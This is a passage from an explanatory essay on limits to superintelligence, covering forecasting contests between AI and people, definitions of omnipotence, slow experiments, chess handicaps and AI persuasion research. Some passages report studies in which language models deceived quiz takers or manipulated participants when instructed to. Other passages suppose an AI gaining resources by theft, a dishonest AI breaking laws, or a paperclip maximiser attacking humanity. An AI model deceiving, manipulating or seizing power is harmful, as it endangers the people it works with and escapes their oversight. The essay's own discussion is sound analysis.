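Neither theorem shows that the limit on prediction is near human level. Both imply that every predictor they cover has a blind spot, however good or bad it is. The program that 101010 defeated has one, and people already predict much better than that program. Likewise, a blind spot in human prediction wouldn't show that nothing could predict much better than people.

Chaos sets more specific limits, which vary widely between systems. A pinball becomes unpredictable in seconds and the weather in weeks, while astronomers can calculate the orbits of the planets tens of millions of years ahead. We have to compare each limit with what people can already do. Forecasting contests allow that comparison for politics and economics, where nobody can calculate the limit from simple geometry.

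### When is a predictor good enough?

Newcomb's problem shows how little accuracy a predictor may need. The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A player sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already guessed what the player will do, and has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it expected the player to take that box alone.

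People often imagine a predictor that is almost never wrong. But suppose it is right with probability *p*, whichever choice the player makes. Evidential decision theory tells people to choose the action that would be the best news about what they will receive. For someone who follows it, the expected winnings are:

- **Opaque box only:** *p* × $1,000,000
- **Both boxes:** (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

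The two choices have the same expected value when *p*, the predictor's accuracy, is 0.5005. Above that, the player should take only the opaque box. At 60% accuracy, taking only the opaque box is worth $600,000 on average, and taking both is worth $401,000.

Under causal decision theory, by contrast, people should consider only what their action can cause. The million is already in the box or it isn't, so they should take both boxes for the extra $1,000, however accurate the predictor is. They still have reason to care about its accuracy, because the better it is at recognising people who reason this way, the less they win on average.

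The 50.05% threshold is so low because one prize is a thousand times larger than the other. In general, an evidential reasoner should take only the opaque box if *p* is greater than 1/2 + *s*/(2*b*), where *s* is the small prize and *b* is the big one. If the big prize were only $2,000, the predictor would have to be right more than 75% of the time. If both prizes were $1,000, the player would have no reason to leave the transparent box behind, even if the predictor were perfect.

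## How much better than people could a forecaster be?

Nobody can calculate how predictable an election is, as they can for the path of a pinball. But people have forecast elections, wars and prices in public contests for years, and everyone in a contest answers the same questions. This makes forecasting one of the best places to look for room to improve on the best humans.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would "not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes the prediction and calls it a great test case. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI has far surpassed people at chess, but they think human limitations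 matter that much in few real-world tasks. They argue that forecasting has high irreducible error and that people are already close to the limit of possible accuracy. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

Their argument depends on both premises. Even if world events are very hard to predict, people could still be far from the limit, which would leave AI plenty of room to improve.

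### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. A forecaster gives an event a probability between 0 and 1, and the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the square of the difference, so lower is better. Someone who says there is a 70% chance of rain scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

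Now suppose that 70% is the best forecast anyone could make with the available information. A forecaster who says 70% will score 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on average, and one who says 60% will score 0.22. In general, if the best possible forecast is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

Here *q*(1 − *q*) is the irreducible error, and (*p* − *q*)² is what a better forecaster could remove.

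Nobody knows *q*. Imagine a forecaster who says 50% for each of a hundred events, half of which then happen. If the events were coin tosses, nobody could have done better. But if a more careful researcher could have worked out every result in advance, they would have scored a perfect 0. The forecaster scores 0.25 in both cases, so we can't tell from the score how close the forecaster came to the limit. The surest way to show that an error was reducible is to reduce it, so Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is much easier to refute than to confirm.

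### Football, films and foreign policy

In 2010 Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves and co-authors compared prediction markets with simple statistical models. In a prediction market, people bet on what will happen, and the price serves as a forecast. The model for American football used only which team was at home and how often each team had won. The model for films' box office takings used only the number of screens that would show the film and how often people had searched for it on Google. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* reports that the markets beat these models by only about 3% for football and 6% for films, measured by root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared miss). Reeves suspects that such models may already be close to the best anyone can do.

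Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replies that sport is a special case because people design it to be unpredictable. Leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, and nobody would watch a sport in which the tallest player automatically won. He also points out that 3% is less trivial than it sounds, because the football market's improvement over the model was half as large as the model's improvement over one that used only which team was at home.

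Goel and Reeves's team anticipated part of this reply. They repeated the football analysis using only games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record, which made up 37% of their data. The best market still missed by 13.0 points and the win-loss model by 13.5, so the market's advantage remained small even when the teams were unevenly matched.

But politics does seem more predictable than football. Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, pays some of those with the best records to forecast professionally. According to Alexander, these professionals beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.13 Brier points, mostly on geopolitical questions, while the sports markets beat it by 0.04. That puts the scores at about 0.12 and 0.21. A well-calibrated forecaster, whose 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time, would score 0.21 by rating every event at either 70% or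 30%, and 0.12 by rating every event at either 86% or 14%.

This shows that the limit for football doesn't apply to politics, but not that political forecasts have more room for improvement, because some of the difference comes from easy questions. Almost anyone can see that the United States is very unlikely to bomb Canada next month, and a superintelligence could hardly improve on that forecast.

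### Three guesses at the ceiling

Alexander then tries to estimate where the ceiling is. He uses a scale on which an average person scores about 0, Metaculus's professionals about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally successful forecasters, scores between 40 and 50. He makes three guesses, or "anchors", each of which assumes that the best possible AI would improve on the best people by as much as some earlier advance:

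| Assumed size of the improvement | Ceiling | AI's average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets over simple models in the 2010 study | 56 | 54% |
| Samotsvety over other professional forecasters | 65 | 56% |
| Chess programs over the best human players | 85 | 62% |

The last column concerns events that do happen but that a market of skilled forecasters puts at 50%.

The chess anchor is based on how much material the best programs can give up and still beat top players, which is now about 2.4 pawns' worth. Alexander rounds this up to three pawns, which he says is about three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster. He then assumes that forecasting has similar room for improvement, about three times the difference between Samotsvety and the professionals.

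These estimates are very rough, as Alexander says. He did some of the conversions roughly, with help from AI. Samotsvety's score of 50 comes from the team's own account of its record, which is partly an advertisement, and one reviewer thought 40 was more realistic. A score of 40 would cut the team's lead over the professionals from 15 points to 5. The same arithmetic would lower the second anchor from 65 to 45 and the chess anchor from 85 to about 55 at most, so all three guesses would lie between 45 and 56.

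More fundamentally, none of the anchors measures irreducible error. We can't learn how predictable a coup is from how badly people play chess. The anchors are useful mainly because they turn a vague dispute about whether people are "near the limit" into one about numbers. Alexander puts the chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters at about 70%, but he accepts that the gain could be much larger or smaller than any of his guesses.

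Moving from 50% to 54% is a bigger improvement than it sounds, because 54% is an average. Suppose the market puts many events at 50%, and a well-calibrated AI rates half of them at 64% and half at 36%. Then 64% of the events that happen will come from the group it rated at 64%, and the other 36% from the group it rated at 36%. Its average forecast for the events that happen is therefore 0.64 × 64% + 0.36 × 36%, or about 54%. An AI at the lowest of the three ceilings could thus divide events that look like coin tosses into fairly likely and fairly unlikely ones. To average 62%, it would have to rate the two groups at about 74% and 26%.

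### The machines draw level

AI forecasters improved quickly between 2025 and 2026. In the Metaculus Cup, people and machines compete on the same questions, usually 50 or 60 of them. NDTV's *AI Beats Humans In Predicting Future At International Competition* (2025) reports that a system from the British start-up Mantic AI finished eighth. In spring 2026 a system from another start-up, Preseen, came third. That summer, forecasters on Metaculus gave a machine only a 15% chance of winning the next Cup.

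*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that machines held five of the top ten places by 20 August. A system called Laertes led the best human by about 661 points to 621. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thought they were close.

A single Cup is weak evidence about who is better, because luck matters a lot over so few questions. Only two of the ten highest-placed people in the spring Cup were in the top ten partway through the summer one. Preseen-Chestnut, one of the leading machines, had dropped to 40th.

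Metaculus also runs a more careful comparison, called FutureEval, in which a team of ten professionals competes against a team of ten AI systems, or bots. In spring 2026, according to Metaculus, the organisers picked the ten bots by their results on a separate set of questions, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through luck on the questions that counted. The professionals had three days to discuss and forecast each question, and the bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. For most questions, the team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

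The score for each question is 100 × ln(*b*/*h*), where *b* is the probability that the bots gave to what actually happened and *h* is the probability that the humans gave to it. A negative score means the humans did better. The last column of this table translates each season's average into a single example:

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' forecast if the humans said 50% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
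| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The professionals' lead of 0.26 points was far too small to distinguish from luck. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time.

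The professionals still looked stronger as individuals. Four of the ten beat every bot, and people took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, much worse than a team of the best ten.

Another test, ForecastBench, supports the same conclusion, but its human predictions are older. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. But the institute, which runs the test, had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. It planned to collect new predictions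 in autumn 2026.

The test's questions are also open to dispute. ForecastBench has "dataset questions", which favour machines because they reward looking up past figures, and "market questions", which are supposed to need more judgment. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some of the market questions also reward looking things up, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment sells forecasts made by people, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable, because reading temperature records faster than a person doesn't show that a machine understands politics better.

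ForecastBench also gives some evidence that people and machines are both close to a limit. On market questions, forecasters receive the current market price, so they can match the market by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price. None beat it by enough to rule out luck, given how many forecasters were in the test. The two that came closest were the superforecasters' median and a system from Cassi AI. If it were easy to do much better than the market, one of them probably should have done so. However, with so many forecasters in the test, a small but real advantage could easily fail to stand out.

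### Why a tie fits both views

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI systems should improve until they match the best people and then stop. If much better forecasting is possible, the systems should reach the same level and then keep improving. One would expect a tie in 2026 in either case.

Chess went through a similar period. Deep Blue lost to Kasparov by 4 points to 2 in 1996 and won by 3½ to 2½ in 1997, which left Kasparov slightly ahead over the twelve games. Later programs played better than either, so the close scores didn't mean that man and machine had reached the same limit. Forecasting may not go the same way, because a forecaster reading a newspaper doesn't have all the information needed to predict a war, whereas a chess player can see everything needed to find the best move.

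The next few years should provide better evidence. In July 2026 Astral Codex Ten estimated that the best AI systems scored about 31 on Alexander's scale and were gaining 0.9 points a month. At that pace, they would score about 53 by July 2028, far above the professionals' 35. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the systems should still be close to the professionals then. Alexander expected the evidence to be fairly clear within a year and decisive within two.

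A small advantage would take longer to detect. The AI that says 64% or 36% where its human opponents say 50% would gain about 25 points whenever it leaned the right way and lose about 33 whenever it leaned the wrong way, for an average lead of 4 points. In spring 2026 the two teams shared 99 questions, and the margin of error was about 3.6 points in either direction, so an advantage of this size could easily go undetected in a single season. Four times as many questions would halve the margin of error.

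The subject of the questions also matters. Narayanan and Kapoor made their prediction about geopolitical events, while FutureEval includes questions about petrol prices and Tesla's deliveries. One of Preseen's systems has already beaten every human in a Metaculus finance contest. That doesn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, but a lead over teams of trained people on elections and wars, across several seasons, would. They would also need to say how large a lead counts as "meaningful". If the ceiling is at Alexander's lowest anchor, AI could reliably beat the best people by a few points and both sides could claim to have been right.

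If AI systems stopped improving at human level, the result would be harder to interpret than if they surpassed people. They might stop there because the remaining error is irreducible, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation, or because they had learned to forecast from human writing and market prices and never got beyond imitation. Their explanation would become more convincing if systems trained in very different ways all stopped at about the same accuracy while continuing to improve at other things.

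### What a few percentage points are worth

In single-zero roulette, the casino wins an even-money bet about 51.4% of the time. That is enough to cover the casino's costs because people place so many bets. A forecaster who wins 54% of even-money bets has a larger edge, but only a 54% chance of being ahead after one bet. That chance rises to about 76% after 100 independent bets of the same size, and to over 99% after 1,000.

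An insurer or a lender makes thousands of similar decisions, so a small improvement in its forecasts can be worth a lot. The same improvement is worth much less for a single decision, because it only helps if it changes what the person does. Someone who will move a concert indoors if the chance of a storm is above 30% will do so whether the forecast is 50% or 54%. Gains over many decisions are less reliable if the forecasts all depend on one assumption, such as that there will be no recession, because they can all fail together.

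AI could change how people use forecasts even if it never becomes more accurate than the best humans. Alexander paid $8 for an AI forecast of whether Americans' rate of respiratory infections would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes and put the probability at 7%. A human superforecaster estimated 5–10%. Hiring a team of superforecasters to research a question like this could take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, so hardly anyone would do it out of curiosity.

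Speed and low cost also allow a machine to use a modest advantage far more often. On Kalshi, a prediction market, an AI can look for mistaken prices in hundreds of markets every week. The founder of one start-up told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million there in seven months. But he didn't expect to repeat this, because his system had already taken most of the easy money and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest.

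## How much power does greater intelligence bring?

A good forecast is of little use to someone who can't act on it. The machine Pinker mocks can act on any forecast, because it is omnipotent as well as omniscient. Philosophers of religion have argued about omnipotence for centuries, partly because it is hard to define without contradiction.

The best-known puzzle about omnipotence is the paradox of the stone. Could an omnipotent being make a stone too heavy for it to move? If so, there could be a stone it can't move, and if not, there is a stone it can't make. Either way, there seems to be something it can't do.

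Descartes seems to have believed that an omnipotent being can do anything, including the impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence* gives an objection that goes back to Maimonides and Thomas Aquinas. It starts from the premise that a being can have the power to bring something about only if that thing is possible. A shapeless cube is impossible, so nothing has the power to make one. A few philosophers reject that premise, but most who write about omnipotence look for a more modest definition.

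Flint and Freddoso (1983), in *Maximal Power*, show how easily a definition of omnipotence can go wrong. If an omnipotent being must be able to perform any task that someone could perform, Smith fails to qualify because he can't say something that only Jones is saying, which is hardly a weakness. If the being only has to be able to perform every task that it could possibly perform itself, then Mr. McEar, who can scratch his left ear and could never do anything else, counts as omnipotent.

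Flint and Freddoso's solution is to define power by outcomes instead of tasks, and to count only outcomes that somebody could bring about. Smith might be able to get Jones to talk, even though he can't do Jones's talking for him. The outcome must also be possible given everything that has happened so far, so a being can have maximal power even if it can't cancel a basketball game played two days ago.

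If a being is omnipotent by nature, a stone it can't move is as impossible as a shapeless cube, so being unable to make one is no weakness. If the being could lose its omnipotence, it could make the stone and then be too weak to move it.

In *Maximal God* (2017), Nagasawa drops the requirement that God be omniscient, omnipotent and perfectly good. He proposes that God has "the maximal consistent set of knowledge, power and benevolence", so if two perfections conflict, God has the best possible combination. In *The maximal God and the problem of evil* (2013), he says this answers nearly all the existing arguments against a perfect being at once, including the paradox of the stone.

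The definition guarantees consistency but doesn't establish how great the best combination is, just as the tallest possible house of cards is consistent by definition but might not be very tall.

Maximal power can also be defined by comparison. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's preferred reading, a being is omnipotent if no other being could have more power overall, even if another could do some particular thing that it can't. Comparing overall power raises the problem of counting domains again. A being that could move a feather to infinitely many places would have infinitely many powers, but we wouldn't call it omnipotent if it couldn't move a boulder.

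A superintelligence would need far less than maximal power, so the paradox of the stone doesn't rule one out. But the definition of superintelligence doesn't specify how much one could accomplish.

The Encyclopedia defines power as ability plus opportunity, and it illustrates the difference between power and ability with two supposedly omnipotent beings. One tries to move a feather while the other tries to hold it still. If neither succeeds, neither is omnipotent, however great their abilities. Power therefore depends on who else is around, unlike skill at algebra. A machine could be far more intelligent than any person and still achieve nothing because a rival machine, or a large number of people, blocked everything it tried.

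### Why physicists don't run the world

Narayanan and Kapoor want the debate about AI to focus on power instead of intelligence. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and argue that people have gained most of their power through technology. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

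The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reached a similar position in 2026. He had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, and someone pointed out that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that he had defined power instead. Presidents are powerful because millions of people accept their authority, and in his view power comes more from trust and cooperation than from brilliant scheming. He gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, although Britain became a world power partly because it had many people like him.

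Patel's definition is close to Legg and Hutter's, but theirs avoids this problem because they compare agents in the same environment, where both start with the same opportunities. A president and a physicist have different opportunities, so to compare their intelligence this way, we would have to see how well the physicist did as president, or how far the president got as an unknown graduate student. Intelligence can therefore mean success at achieving goals without meaning the same thing as power.

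Patel suggests that extreme power may be less closely related to abstract intelligence than to height. But the most powerful people also differ in luck, ambition and family connections, which can hide the effect of intelligence. One reader of his essay asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. The differences in intelligence between people are also small compared with the difference between people and chimpanzees, which have no say in what people do with their forests.

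Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people had much the same brains 50,000 years ago, when they had no cities or engines. That is a good reason to think that intelligence isn't sufficient for power, and that a new mind might need a long time to develop whatever else it needed. It is a weaker reason to credit technology instead of intelligence, since people had to invent the technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) makes this objection and adds that powerful people don't need to be physicists because they can hire them. An AI could also hire people and other AIs.

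The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI companies will use superintelligence in this way, for example to influence officials who could cut red tape. The AI in that example starts with the company's money, lawyers and contacts. An AI without a sponsor would have to earn or steal its first resources. The claim that intelligence brings tools, money and allies is therefore plausible, but how quickly it does so depends heavily on what the AI starts with and whether anyone is trying to stop it.

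### Waiting for the experiment

In the debate that Aaronson published in 2022, Pinker gave another reason why a sped-up Einstein might disappoint. He argued that "speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold", because scientists need particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials, and the data arrive "at a rate set by the world". Scientists also use the data to decide which theories to try next, so slow data delay their thinking too.

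Some arithmetic shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that a project spends a share *w* of its time waiting for the world and the rest on thinking. If the thinking becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

| Share of time spent waiting | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | Speed-up if thinking is 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
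| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 |

If half of a project's time goes to waiting, faster thinking can at most double its speed, and thinking ten times faster already achieves most of that gain.

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), describes the same effect as a fall in the "marginal returns to intelligence". He borrows the idea from economics. An air force needs planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots does little good. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in high expectations of AI, but his essay is one of the more careful attempts to say where intelligence stops helping. He lists five things that can hold it back:

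- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals develop at their own pace
- a lack of data, as in particle physics, where there are many ingenious theories and too few results to choose between them
- complexity and chaos, which limit how far ahead anyone can predict
- people, including their laws, their habits and their governments
- the laws of physics

Amodei applies this list to "powerful AI", which he imagines as millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He rejects both the view that it would transform the world within days and the view that it would add very little. He expects the limits to bind tightly at first and then, except for the laws of physics, to loosen as the AI finds ways around them. For instance, it could design a test that uses cells in a dish instead of live animals,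 or help build a larger particle accelerator.

The formula above leaves this out because it treats the waiting time as fixed. Twenty experiments that take three months each and must be done in order will take five years. Even a slow-thinking scientist who can tell which five matter will finish in fifteen months. Pinker's point about experiments is therefore a better argument against speed than against quality, which he considered essential to scientific progress.

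It is hard to estimate how many experiments a better mind could skip. Amodei thinks that more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things. He believes that many more talented researchers could make at least ten times as many of these discoveries. He argues that the same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck, and that many could have come earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes.

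This is suggestive, but both patterns have other explanations. Someone who has made one great discovery gets more money, better students and a larger laboratory, which help with the next. And an idea that looks obvious afterwards may have been one of thousands that looked equally promising at the time. An AI searching for the next CRISPR would have to choose among thousands of such ideas, and might still need to test many of them.

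Defenders of fast progress also point out that people sometimes blame the world for slow learning when the learner is inefficient. Narayanan and Kapoor cite self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because companies had to limit the risks of each round of testing. The AI Futures Project replies that some teenagers drive passably after 10 or 20 hours of practice, so driving on real roads can't be what makes learning slow. Those teenagers have already spent some sixteen years learning how objects and people move, but their example still shows that a learner can need far less driving experience than the cars did. The comparison doesn't apply to a drug trial that must wait five years to find out whether patients survive that long.

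Institutions may be harder to change than nature. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although better technology exists and the drawbacks of not using it are obvious. They also argue that in competitive fields such as legal services, greater productivity can lead to an arms race that benefits nobody. If both sides in a lawsuit get an AI that writes better arguments, both are more capable than before, but neither is more likely to win.

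Amodei's fourth limit, laws and customs, constrains an AI that has the right values, but one with bad values might break them. Amodei acknowledges this only in passing, saying that in that case "we're back to talking about risks". *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on those risks, keeps the same definition of powerful AI. Slow experiments would delay both an honest and a dishonest AI, but the rules that would slow an honest one's search for a cancer drug provide much less reassurance about a dishonest one.

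### How many pawns is skill worth?

Chess gives a rough measure of how far skill can make up for a lack of resources. A stronger player can give a weaker one a handicap by starting without some pieces. Players traditionally value a knight or bishop at three pawns, a rook at five and a queen at nine, so each side's starting material, excluding the king, is worth 39 pawns.

According to Astral Codex Ten, when computers first beat the world chess champion, a handicap of one pawn was enough to give people the advantage again. The handicap needed has since risen to 2.4 pawns. Nearly three decades of progress have therefore raised the machines' advantage from under 3% of the value of the starting pieces to about 6%.

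The six per cent figure applies to programs that no grandmaster can hope to beat on equal terms. On the usual rating system, a player rated 750 points above an opponent should score about 99% of the available points, so the result is almost certain when the pieces are equal. Giving the weaker player a few extra pieces can cancel that advantage.

Handicap matches broadly fit Alexander's estimate, but they show that it depends on the conditions. In 2016 the chess program Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, with a different handicap in each, including a missing pawn. Komodo won by 2½ to 1½. In 2020 it gave up a knight, worth about three pawns, against the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon and lost by 5 to 1. These results suggest that the largest handicap it could overcome was between one pawn and three.

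Since then, versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, that were built for handicap games have beaten grandmasters in fast online games despite starting without a knight. An ordinary program chooses the move that works best against the strongest reply, so when it is behind, it may choose a move that loses slowly. The handicap versions favor positions in which a person is likely to go wrong, and in a fast game the person has only seconds to avoid the mistake. Greater skill therefore helps more against an opponent who is in a hurry, and still more if it includes knowledge of that opponent's weaknesses.

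Nobody knows how large a handicap a perfect chess player could overcome. Alexander asked the AI model Claude Fable, and its answer was that a perfect player could beat grandmasters with a handicap of at most three to five pawns, but not without a queen. He couldn't follow its explanation, so this is weak evidence. If the estimate is right, perfect play can make up for at most about 13% of a side's starting material, by the standard point values.

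A superintelligence with 80% of its opponents' resources would not necessarily lose. Chess players can't buy more pieces or recruit their opponent's, but outside chess, people can turn a small advantage into more resources and use those to gain a larger one. Someone who starts with 1% of a rival's wealth will catch up in less than twelve years if their wealth grows 50% a year relative to the rival's. Grandmasters have also spent most of their lives studying a game with fixed rules, and they can draw on centuries of analysis. In a newer field, such as the security of a particular computer network, the best people may be much further from perfect performance.

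Chess may also make skill look more valuable than it is elsewhere. A chess program can practise by playing itself millions of times, but nobody can rehearse a coup or a merger that often. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy also mislead us about the value of skill, because people designed them to reward strategic reasoning. Chess also has only two players, whereas people frightened by a machine might join forces against it.

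### Changing minds

Much human power consists of getting other people to do things. Flint and Freddoso include this in their account of maximal power. In one of their examples, a mother gets her child to choose Rice Krispies freely by making the only alternative a cereal the child hates. An AI that was far better than people at persuasion could gain a great deal of power without owning anything.

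Narayanan and Kapoor expect trained people to keep up with AI at persuasion, as in forecasting, at least when the aim is to get someone to act against their own interests. That condition is important because most experiments measure opinions, which people can change without losing anything. In others, participants have little to lose. They mention one in which participants could give a £20 bonus to charity, and they point out that people often give to charity anyway.

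*AI is Not Normal Technology* says evidence is already refuting the prediction, and cites *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), in which Francesco Salvi and colleagues assigned 900 people to short online debates against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received a few personal details, such as the participant's age, education and political affiliation. Participants reported how far they agreed with a statement before and after the debate. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with personal details was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time. Without the details, its advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

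This doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because the human opponents were ordinary participants with no training in persuasion, and nobody had to act against their own interests.

A much larger study casts some doubt on the idea that smarter models will be far more persuasive. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain talk to 19 language models about 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Making the model larger or giving it personal information about the user mattered less. The models persuaded people mainly by supplying a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

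Larger models are usually more capable in general, so the result suggests that general ability and persuasiveness don't always increase together. It doesn't establish a limit on persuasiveness, because all 19 models were well short of superintelligence, and a more capable one might discover a better technique than piling up facts.

Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues came closer to testing self-interest. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), participants earned more for answering quiz questions correctly. Either a person or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk them into an assigned answer, and the human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding. When the assigned answer was wrong, participants chose it about 46% of the time with the AI and about 35% with a human persuader.

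The quiz takers lost money, so in one sense the AI persuaded them to act against their self-interest. But they did so unknowingly, because they wanted the right answer and believed a false statement about which one it was. It is unclear whether Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction covers this kind of deception or only cases in which people knowingly harm themselves. Fraud works by deception, so an AI that excelled only at deceiving people could still do plenty of damage. The human persuaders were again amateurs, although they at least had a reason to try.

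*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Google DeepMind, 2026) tested a model in conversations about public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. When instructed to manipulate people, the model changed what some of them believed and did. But its success varied between topics and countries, and using manipulative tactics more often didn't reliably make it more successful. These results make it hard to treat persuasion as a single skill, let alone to predict how a much more intelligent system would perform.

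*AI is Not Normal Technology* also cites the suicides of a fourteen-year-old and a Belgian man after conversations with chatbots, and the case of a man who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II after a chatbot may have encouraged him. The harm in these cases is far greater than the loss of a quiz bonus, but they can't show that the chatbots were more persuasive than people, because we don't know what would have happened without the chatbots, or if a human companion had said the same things.

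The AI Futures Project argues from human variation instead. Someone who had only met the people of one village wouldn't know that anyone could be as charismatic as Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan, so we shouldn't assume that the most persuasive person known is as persuasive as possible. This is a sound reason to expect that greater persuasiveness is possible, but it doesn't establish how much greater. Even Reagan failed to persuade about 40% of voters in 1984, when he won 49 of the 50 states.

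A fairer test would compare the AI with professionals and give participants a strong reason to resist. Researchers could give each participant a password, promise a substantial payment for keeping it secret, and warn that someone will try to extract it. If the AI succeeded much more often than experienced fraud investigators or salespeople, and continued to do so as the payment rose, that would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

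## Can superiority be defined only by comparison with us?

People can tell that someone else's forecasts are better than their own without knowing how good a forecast can be. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a standard of this kind, which compares a machine only with whoever is judging it. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent efficient relative to you, within a domain, if it "never makes a real error that you can systematically predict in advance". The term comes from economics and doesn't refer to saving time or energy. Efficiency is epistemic when it concerns the agent's beliefs and instrumental when it concerns its plans.

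### Errors nobody can foresee

A superintelligence could not work out exactly how many hydrogen atoms there are in the Sun, because no instrument could measure the Sun precisely enough. The number is roughly 10^57, so an estimate that was 1% off would miss by about 10^55 atoms, tens of thousands of times as many as the Earth contains. But it would be odd to predict that the machine will guess 10% too low because hydrogen atoms are so light. As Arbital points out, the machine also knows how light they are, and can make any correction we would.

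If *x* is the true number and *e* is the machine's estimate, epistemic efficiency requires that

E(*x* − *e* | *e*) = 0

where E is our own expectation, given the estimate and everything else we know. In other words, once we have heard the estimate, we have no reason to think it is too high or too low.

It isn't enough for the errors to cancel out overall. Suppose a forecaster's 90% forecasts come true 75% of the time and their 10% forecasts come true 25% of the time. Their average error may be zero, but anyone who knows this record and hears "90%" can predict that the forecast is too high. Good calibration isn't enough either. In a town where it rains on half of all days, someone who forecasts a 50% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but anyone who looks at the clouds can do better.

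The closest real example is the price of a heavily traded share. Suppose a share costs $100 today and has a one in four chance of being worth $130 next month and a three in four chance of being worth $90. Next month's price will certainly differ from $100, but its expected value is 0.25 × $130 + 0.75 × $90 = $100, so nobody can expect to profit by betting on the direction. (Real shares also rise slowly on average, which rewards people for taking the risk.) If someone claims he can reliably foresee 10% monthly changes in the shares of America's largest companies, economists will suspect that he has been lucky. Arbital recommends at least as much scepticism towards people who think they can correct an efficient machine.

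An efficient machine therefore doesn't have to be omniscient. It can be ignorant of next month's share prices, and its estimate of how many atoms the Sun contains can be off by a very large number, as long as we can't tell in advance which way it will be wrong.

### Plans nobody can improve

An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to us if we can't think of a plan that would serve its goals better than the one it chooses. We judge the plan by the agent's own goals, which we may hate, and consider only the options it has.

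Arbital's usual example is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose someone predicts that it will attack humanity tomorrow, but we notice that it would probably make far more paperclips if it waited a year. If the machine is efficient, we should doubt the prediction. If it attacks tomorrow anyway, we probably missed a flaw in waiting or an advantage in attacking. We also can't conclude that it will wait, because a third plan may be better than either.

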